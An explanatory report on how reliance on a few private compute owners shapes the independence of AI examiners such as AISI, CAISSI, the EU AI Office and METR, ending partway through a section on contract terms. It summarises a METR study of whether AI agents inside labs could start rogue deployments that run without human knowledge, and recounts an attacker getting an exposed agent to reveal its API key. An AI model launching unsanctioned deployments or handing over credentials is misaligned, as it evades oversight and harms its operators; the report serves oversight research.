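# How reliance on a few private computing providers affects public oversight of AI

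## Who owns AI computing power and who examines AI companies

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking, on the public's behalf, what AI companies say about their products. A developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model, may claim that its model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon, or that the model's safeguards withstand attack. An examiner is any body that checks such claims, whether or not it is part of a government. Checking usually means running the model, often many thousands of times, and large models need specialised, expensive computers. A few private companies own most of these computers. Some of those companies also train models, invest in other developers, or rent out the machines that a model under examination runs on. An examiner may therefore need help from the industry it examines. How much this matters depends first on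 who owns the machines, who uses them and what examiners can legally demand.

### Chips, weights and tokens

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications at once. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) identify AI chips by their circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), support for the short, low-precision numbers common in AI work, and memory fast enough to feed those circuits. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium. People in the field call the processing capacity of such chips "compute".

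A data centre is a building or campus that houses chips along with their power supply, cooling and network cables. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it had 200,000 chips, that its hardware cost $7 billion, and that it needed 300 megawatts of power, about as much as 250,000 households use. Other sites have since overtaken it.

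A company that wants compute can buy chips or pay to use someone else's over the internet, which is called cloud rental. The provider (the company supplying the compute) keeps the physical machines, and the customer decides what software runs on them.

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs become useful, and inference means running the finished model. Because the weights are stored as a file, anyone with a copy can run the model on any hardware large enough. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called "open-weight". OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private.

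Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing each token takes some computation, so companies measure and bill use by the token. Most outsiders reach a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's answer. The model's weights stay on those servers. An examiner with only API access needs hardly any chips of its own because the model runs on chips belonging to the developer or its cloud provider, but the examiner can use them only as long as those companies allow it.

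### Who owns the chips

No public register of AI chips exists. The most detailed open estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These five are the largest US "hyperscalers", or companies with the biggest data-centre fleets.

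Google owns far more AI computing power than any other top US hyperscaler. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its share at roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any single top US hyperscaler. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, though Epoch doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

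Epoch adds up different kinds of chip by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's highest rated number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100, so a chip with twice the H100's rated peak counts as two. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold worldwide.

The H100-equivalent is a convenient but crude unit. It measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, which real work rarely reaches. Inference in particular depends on how fast a chip can read weights from memory and exchange data with other chips, and the unit accounts for neither. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that includes both factors. Most of what examiners do with a model is inference, so two providers with the same number of H100-equivalents might be able to run quite different amounts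 of testing.

The ownership shares also rest on a good deal of inference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) explains that Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers brought in approximately half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the hyperscalers, then checks the result against each company's reported spending on equipment. In another version of the finding, published in its newsletter, Epoch puts the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60%. It is safe to say that five companies own around 70% of AI compute and that their share has been rising slowly, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

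### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most prominent AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller company that specialises in AI chips. Epoch also estimates the total compute that five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. It gives each estimate a range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

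| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company, plus some rental |
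| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres |

The width of the ranges depends on what each company discloses. OpenAI has published the electrical power of its data centres (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier), and Epoch can estimate the number of chips from that figure with fair confidence. Google and Meta do not reveal how they divide their chips among their AI laboratories, their other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers, so Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or much less.

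Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that these developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but describes the underlying figures as more tentative than Epoch's usual work. The main uncertainty is how long new chips sit idle between sale and installation. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the medians in the table, which add up to 6.1 million, make up 38% of that. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%.

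The rest of the compute goes to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models, to image, video and biology models, and to the recommender systems that choose what appears in a social media feed. Everyone outside the five hyperscalers owns only about 29% of all AI compute, so a large part of this remainder must belong to the hyperscalers. An examiner therefore can't assume that it is available to use.

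The remainder may also shrink. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world total tripled. In a scenario from Epoch's article, OpenAI and Anthropic begin with a 20% share and keep up that difference in pace. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80% within five. The article presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, because growth on that scale would soon run into limits on how many chips the industry can make and pay for.

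Some AI companies also rent computing power from their competitors. Google trains models that compete with Anthropic's and is one of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, from xAI, another direct competitor. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon as suppliers.

It is sometimes unclear whose compute is being used. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but Microsoft runs the machines. Epoch estimates that counting this compute as OpenAI's might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter, and by half at most. An examiner studying how a model behaves in ordinary use may therefore have to deal with two companies, only one of which trained the model.

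### The private and public shares

Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of the world's AI capacity. In early 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Six years later Colossus had more than 50 times its performance. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, calculates that the total computing power of public systems still grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private systems grew 2.7-fold. At those rates the ratio of private to public compute grows by half every year.

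This 80% is not comparable with the 71% in the ownership data, because the two datasets count different things. Epoch's ownership data starts from chip sales and assigns the chips to their buyers, wherever the buyers put them. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources for individual systems, each on a single campus and with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it began operating. They found about 500 such systems from 2019 onwards, which they estimate make up only 10–20% of existing capacity.

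The sample could mislead, although Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. They note that Google hardly publicises its TPU installations, so the sample underrepresents the chips of the world's largest single owner. The true private share was therefore probably above 80%, though counting secret government machines would lower it.

The most recent year in this series is still 2025. The ownership data sets a rough ceiling on the public share of AI compute at the end of that year. The five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute and Chinese owners held about 5%, which leaves about 24%. That remainder includes the compute owned by CoreWeave and every other cloud company, xAI, all other private owners and every public body outside China.

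### The examiners

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says the institute was needed because most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. AISI was to supply evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", but ministers gave it no power to require them. The paper describes AISI as "not a regulator", makes information sharing voluntary, and leaves responsibility for releasing a model with others.

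That was the policy of an earlier government, but the legal position looks much the same. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from July 2026, describes AISI as lacking direct regulatory powers. AISI does have influence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, and the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list vulnerabilities that AISI found. But a developer that refused to work with AISI would not be breaking any rule that AISI can enforce.

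The American counterpart has had three names in three years but has stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest change fits a wider one in federal vocabulary. According to the note on *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), NASA has been rewording its material to follow an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".

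NIST's CAISSI is meant to both examine the AI industry and serve it. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is the industry's main point of contact in the US government. It leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and is also responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

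Examiners can sometimes get good access to AI models without a legal right to it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets its access through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all of which are part of companies that own large stocks of chips. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with weakened or removed safeguards, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

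But no developer or other federal agency has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings, as Transformer points out, and no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities. The US government can still stop a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Transformer reported that the centre, then called CAISI, had only a peripheral part in the decision. Transformer also reported that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. That halt cannot have been complete or permanent, since NIST's page has news of an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

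The centre's leadership has been unsteady too. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director took over as acting head.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept the American arrangement voluntary. One section told several agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That section also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

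Congress has considered going further. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write the centre into law. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that government and third parties continuously test advanced models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that her plan had no legislative text and left enforcement for later discussion.

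The EU AI Office is a regulator and can compel a developer to open a model to it, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and applies the sections of the EU's 2024 AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these fines.

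METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. It began as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete without human help, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR is not part of any government and has no legal powers. It can test models that are already on sale, as any customer can, but it needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release or to examine more than the model's answers.

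## What independence and dependence mean for an examiner

An examiner is independent to the extent that it can choose its tests, reach its findings and publish them without the consent of those it examines, or of anyone else with a stake in the result. It can have some of these freedoms and lack others. METR, for example, has more of them with models already on sale than with unreleased ones. Relying on a supplier that has no stake in the result does not make an examiner less independent. Every examiner needs electricity, for instance, but a power company seldom has a stake in how a chatbot performs on a virology test.

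### Independence in law and in practice

Political scientists who study regulators distinguish formal independence, which the law grants, from actual independence, which a regulator shows in its daily work. In *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies*, Fabrizio Gilardi (2002) built an index of formal independence from features of an agency's legal design, such as the length of its head's term, the grounds for dismissing the head, the source of its budget and the power of ministers to overturn its decisions.

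Most AI examiners would score poorly on such an index. AISI is an office inside a ministry, and CAISI has no founding statute to score. The EU AI Office has strong powers over developers, including fines, but as a department of the European Commission it answers to the Commission's leadership and has little protection from it.

Legal protection doesn't guarantee independence in practice. Martino Maggetti (2007), in *De Facto Independence after Delegation*, compared 16 Western European regulators and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) studied a larger set of agencies in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* and found that formal independence helps produce independence in practice. Both results can hold, because a tendency across many agencies allows many exceptions. A statute therefore helps,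 but the best evidence of a particular examiner's independence is its conduct, above all whether it has published something its suppliers or ministers disliked.

Maggetti also treats independence from politicians and independence from the regulated firms as separate, and an examiner can have one without the other. A state-funded body with its own computers may be safe from pressure by companies, but a minister can still silence it. A charity that takes no orders from ministers may still need favours from the companies it studies.

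Political pressure does not always help the industry. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of the American centre. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A government that controls an examiner could make it treat some companies more harshly than others.

### Emerson's account of dependence

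The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

Power of A over B = Dependence of B on A

In Emerson's equation, B's dependence on A grows with B's need for what A controls, and shrinks as the same thing becomes easier to get elsewhere. Emerson gave no units for either quantity, so the equation can only rank situations by how dependent B is. For an examiner, dependence means needing something that another party controls and being unable to get it elsewhere in time and at a bearable cost.

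Suppose an examiner needs 500 chips for two weeks to test an open-weight model, and must report within a month. If five cloud companies have that many chips free, a refusal from one of them delays the examiner by a few days while it moves its software. If only one company has them free that month, a refusal ends the test. The examiner needs the same chips in both cases, but is more dependent in the second because it has no alternative provider. Now suppose the model is closed. The examiner could own 5,000 chips and still be unable to start, because it has no copy of the weights and depends almost entirely on the developer for access. An assessment of an examiner's independence therefore has to identify whom it depends on and for what.

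Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that dependence also increases with the supplier's discretion over the resource. A cloud company that must by law serve every customer on equal terms has less power over an examiner than one that can choose its customers, even if both own the same number of chips.

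Dependence is usually mutual. A developer may want an outside examiner's report to reassure customers or governments, which gives the examiner some power. Emerson described four ways the weaker side can reduce the imbalance. An examiner could design tests that need less compute, or find another supplier. It could make its approval more valuable to the developer, for instance if a law made approval a condition of sale. It could also agree on common terms with other examiners, so that a developer who dislikes one examiner cannot turn to a more pliable one.

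Power in Emerson's sense is a capacity that someone can have without ever using it. A provider that has never interfered with a test may still be able to. By the same reasoning, showing that an examiner depends on a company does not establish that the company has distorted the examiner's findings.

### Capture, market power and sovereignty

Three other problems often accompany dependence, and people discussing AI companies sometimes run them together. Each can occur alone.

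Regulatory capture, roughly as Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define it in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A dispute that the US Supreme Court decided in 2015 is a fairly pure example. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, and the board ordered people who were not dentists to stop offering cheap teeth whitening. The industry got its way because its members sat on the board. No dentist dominated the market or controlled a scarce resource that the board needed.

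Market power is a company's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing too many customers. In August 2024 a US federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general web search. Despite Google's market power, the Justice Department, which brought the case, did not need the company's goodwill to examine it, because the department could obtain Google's documents and testimony through the court.

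Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to make or control the technology it relies on. New Zealand has not mass-produced cars since its last assembly plants closed in 1998, so it has very little sovereignty over cars. But it buys them from many competing foreign makers, and a New Zealand inspector can fail any car without its maker's permission.

Dependence can likewise exist without the other three. Suppose an American examiner wants to test an unreleased model from a small American developer with 1% of the market. The developer has no market power and has captured nobody, and no foreign country is involved. But only the developer has the weights, so the examiner would need its agreement to test the model even if the largest cloud companies were broken up.

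### Renting at list price

An examiner that rents cloud capacity at the published price looks like any other customer. If it rents from Amazon to test an open-weight model that Meta trained, it is independent by any reasonable standard, because Amazon has little reason to care about the result and other suppliers offer similar machines. If it tests a model from Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested, Amazon has a stake in the result. The examiner would then need Amazon's consent only if it could not take the work elsewhere. For a closed model it has few alternatives, because only the developer and the clouds the developer has authorised can run the model.

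An examiner that pays full price has no discount or gift to lose, which removes one source of pressure. But the provider could still refuse to serve it, and a published price doesn't guarantee that chips will be available in the week the examiner needs them. So this examiner's independence depends less on what it pays than on how many other suppliers could do the job in time.

### METR's free tokens

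METR accepts no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of tokens they give it. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it must reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in the assessments they affect. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. Its income comes from foundations, individual donors, AISI, and a small contract to advise the EU AI Office. Barnes, METR's founder and a former OpenAI employee, sold all her OpenAI equity to limit real or apparent conflicts with METR's work.

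A theft in March 2026 gave outsiders an idea of how large the gifts can be. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, and AI-written code had mistakenly left the machine's login page open. An attacker found the page and asked an agent for its API key, the password that lets a program use a developer's models. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of tokens, all of which a developer had given METR for free.

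METR was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic seemed normal. It also received no bill that would have alerted it, and at that time it could not set a spending limit on such a key. The $600,000 is for the thief's use, and METR's own use could be higher or lower. At the thief's pace, a year's tokens would cost about $10 million.

METR could probably afford to pay for much of this. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, and $600,000 is less than 1% of that. So for models already on sale, the free tokens save METR money but aren't essential to its work. If one developer withdrew them, METR could buy tokens like any other customer, though only from the same developer or its cloud partners.

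Money can't replace the rest of what METR receives, which has no list price. METR sometimes works with unreleased models, models whose safeguards the developer has switched off, and a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, which ordinary customers don't see.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how that need affects an examiner's conduct. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the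 project without the public learning of it. The companies could also redact that information, and METR noted only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR writes that its reliance on good relations with the companies influenced both the option of a silent exit and its own reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

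These are real limits, and they affected what METR published more than what it tested. METR still reached the unwelcome conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. It stands by its findings. METR links the compromises to working relationships in general and does not mention the tokens, which fits the view that access is the stronger source of dependence.

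Apollo Research, another non-governmental group that tests AI models, by contrast generally asks the organisations that commission its work for a market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. The group refuses payment that depends on the outcome and turns down any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also removes staff with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

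Under Emerson's account, neither policy is plainly better. An examiner that relies on paying clients can afford to lose one if it has many, but not if it has only one. An examiner funded by donations can still pay its staff after losing a developer's goodwill, but the developer may end its access. Charities are not the only organizations offered free computing. Amazon's cloud business has promised credits to a research fund run by AISI.

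### A public computer with private chips

A government that builds its own AI computer usually fills it with one company's chips. Summit, the US government supercomputer that was the world's fastest in 2019, used Nvidia processors for AI work. Nvidia has since invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and publishes its own models, so it has some stake in what examiners find.

The examiner's dependence on Nvidia changes over time. It may be high before the purchase, if no other chip runs the examiner's software as well. Once the chips are installed and paid for, Nvidia can't easily take them back, and an examiner in the middle of a test needs little from the company beyond repairs and software updates. The examiner depends on Nvidia again when the machine wears out or becomes too slow. An examiner whose tests take weeks can therefore be quite independent of Nvidia while testing, even if its government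 will need the company again in five years.

A public computer also leaves a non-American government short of technological sovereignty, but the examiner can still use it to test an American developer's open-weight model without asking that developer. To test a closed model on it, the examiner needs the developer to hand over the weights. Whichever government department allocates time on the computer also gains some of the power over the examiner that a cloud company would otherwise have had.

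### CAISSI and the White House

The American centre's trouble in 2026 came from its own government. No statute protected the centre's head or gave it a right to publish.

In June, officials ordered the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", but neither confirmed nor explained the pause.

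The order itself made some testing secret. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote in a letter to the White House that the order calls for a classified process to measure the hacking abilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd supported the agency's role but asked the administration to let the centre publish its own research "to the extent possible".

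There is a good case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. But the reported pause covered the centre's public model reviews in general, and Congress had trouble getting a reason for it. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to justify the halt by 1 September. He also complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's own AI plan it was supposed to study them and publish as appropriate.

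Besides the GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre published at least one other during this period, a July assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Khanna's letter cites its finding that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Two reports on Chinese models are weak evidence that the centre could have published an embarrassing finding about an American company.

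In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official said the reason for the plan was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official told The Information that the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If that is right, the invitation came before the June pause, and one of the people who told the centre to stop publishing already had a share in running it.

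The next month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the change had begun, at least informally. Two anonymous former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It issued a statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force, continued American leadership, and a report on risks that he had commissioned.

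The National Cyber Director's office has also declined to produce key documents on the wider testing scheme, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did so after the administration reached an agreement in September with a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, following a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act.

By the definition used here, CAISSI lost much of its actual independence in June, when it needed the White House's consent to publish. The evidence that its staff now answer to the White House is weaker because it comes from anonymous officials, and no public record shows that anyone altered a finding. Computing power played no visible part in this. A centre with its own chips and a full copy of every model's weights would have received the same instruction and had no more legal ground to refuse it.

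## How reliance on providers could weaken an examiner

CAISSI's losses in 2026 came from its own government. A different worry is that private computing providers could restrain an examiner without giving it any order, because it needs them. The argument for this worry has five premises.

1. Examiners need compute, or access to models, that only a few companies can supply.
2. Those companies are under examination themselves, or profit from companies that are.
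3. Other sources are too small, or take too long to arrange.
4. The supplier can therefore set conditions, watch the work, delay it or withdraw.
5. The examiner, knowing this, changes what it tests or what it publishes.

If all five hold, oversight is weaker than it looks. Someone could accept the rest of the argument but deny that examiners actually give way, which is a separate question about how people behave.

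### How well the premises hold

The claim that few companies can supply an examiner is true almost by definition for closed models, but it is much weaker for compute. Chips not owned by the five hyperscalers total nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, though Chinese companies and governments hold some of them. A test that needs 500 chips would use about one in 40,000 of the world's total.

Most large computing providers have a stake in what examiners find. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft train their own models, and CoreWeave's business depends partly on renting chips to OpenAI. A provider's interests can also conflict. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it, so a damning report on an Anthropic model could cost Google money as a shareholder but win it customers as a rival. It is therefore hard to predict whether a provider would prefer a harsh or a lenient report, but pressure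 in either direction would compromise the examiner's independence.

There is good evidence that spare chips are scarce. In the UK House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), CoreWeave executive Ben Richardson testified that the company's backlog of unfilled orders grew from $23 billion to $55 billion in one quarter. Hugh Milward of Microsoft told the same hearing that chips were "very expensive and hard to find". But cloud capacity is partly interchangeable, and a small customer can often find space where a large one can't. Staff at the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, warned in a January 2025 report that moving between AI clouds or types of chip can take a long time. They were writing about developers, who build large training systems around particular hardware, whereas an examiner running a finished open-weight model has much less to move.

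A provider has considerable power over an examiner studying closed models, but only modest power over one studying open-weight models. A contract can reduce that power further, because an examiner that has reserved chips for a fixed term can sue if the provider takes them back.

The last premise is the hardest to test, because outsiders can't see the report an examiner would have written under other conditions. METR's admission that it left out some unflattering claims is direct evidence, though it concerned relations with developers, not the supply of compute. Applying the argument to compute requires showing how relying on a provider could put pressure on an examiner, and there are six plausible ways this could happen.

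### Price and rationing

A provider could make examination too expensive. The best-documented test of this idea is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows orders for US stocks and options from the moment a customer places them until they are changed, cancelled or carried out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ordered its creation in 2012 so that regulators could reconstruct market events and investigate misconduct. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, own CAT LLC, the company that operates the database. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), supplies the computing.

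In 2016 the SEC expected the central database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, according to SEC (2026). CAT LLC later cut that budget to $188 million, including $122 million for cloud hosting.

Trading volume explains most of the overrun. The original plan called for handling 58 billion records a day. According to an SEC fee notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026), the database took in an average of 792 billion a day in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.45 trillion on its busiest day.

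Amazon does not seem to have exploited its position. Cloud fees were $136 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2024, while the number of recorded events rose from 109 trillion to 154 trillion, which reduced the cost per million events from about $1.25 to $0.88. CAT LLC credits its own technical improvements for this, so the fall doesn't prove that Amazon lowered its prices. But such a fall would be unlikely if Amazon were overcharging a customer that couldn't easily leave.

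Cost still helped to shrink the database. The firms under surveillance pay for it, with brokers covering two-thirds of the budgeted cost and the exchanges and FINRA covering the rest. The large trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group sued over the funding plan and won in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) quotes the SEC's chairman saying afterwards that the system had to become more efficient, "especially after the recent decision". In March 2026 the SEC approved cuts that it expects to save $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

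Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*, a law firm's summary of the proposal, describes what regulators stood to lose. Keeping less data, including deleting most records after three years, would save $23.5–32 million a year in cloud costs. No longer reprocessing late data would save another $14–19 million, and scrapping a search tool that regulators seldom used would save about $3 million. The SEC modified the proposal before approving it and judged that the core functions would survive. Some firms had wanted a deeper change, arguing that regulators should not be able to follow one trader's activity across several brokers.

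An AI examiner could face the same problem, because opponents of oversight can attack a large computing bill without openly opposing oversight, even if the provider charges fair prices. But an examiner can limit its bill more easily than the audit trail can, since the audit trail must record every order, whether or not anyone looks at it. An examiner chooses how many tests to run and can stop when it has learned enough. And because the British government funds AISI, the developers AISI tests have no fee to challenge in court.

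Rationing is probably the more realistic danger. When chips are short, a provider has to decide whom to serve first. FTC staff found an internal document in which a cloud company employee complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using up scarce chips and "driving hoarding behavior". An examiner that wants 500 chips for two weeks would face a long wait under these conditions, even if no one meant to delay it. The delay matters most when a developer is about to release a model and the examiner's report is useful only if it comes out before the release.

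### Gifts

AISI's Alignment Project, a research fund launched in July 2025, is the clearest example of a cloud company giving computing power to a public examiner's programme. Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced more than £15 million for the fund and up to £5 million in AWS credits. An AWS executive said researchers would use the free credits to run control experiments and "stress test the safety of AI models".

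The fund has since grown. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic support it, alongside governments and charities, so AISI runs a grant programme with help from companies whose models it tests.

However, the credits go to outside researchers, and AISI does not need them to test a model. If AWS had withdrawn the credits, AISI would have lost part of a grant programme and kept its own computers and staff. AISI also says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so a donor has no immediate renewal to threaten to withhold. A donor has the most power when the recipient has come to rely on further gifts. METR is closer to that situation because it uses donated tokens in its own evaluations.

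Researchers can spend AWS credits only at AWS, and may write software that works best there. Some of the methods examiners use in a few years could then be easier to run on Amazon's machines than elsewhere. This would make examiners somewhat more dependent on Amazon, but it would take a long time, and other providers could offer credits of their own.

### Contract terms

Software companies have restricted the publication of tests before. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published comparisons in which Oracle's database performed poorly. Oracle responded with a licence term that forbade customers to publish performance results without its consent, and other database companies copied it. People in the industry still call such a term a DeWitt clause. Oracle is now one of the five largest owners of AI compute.

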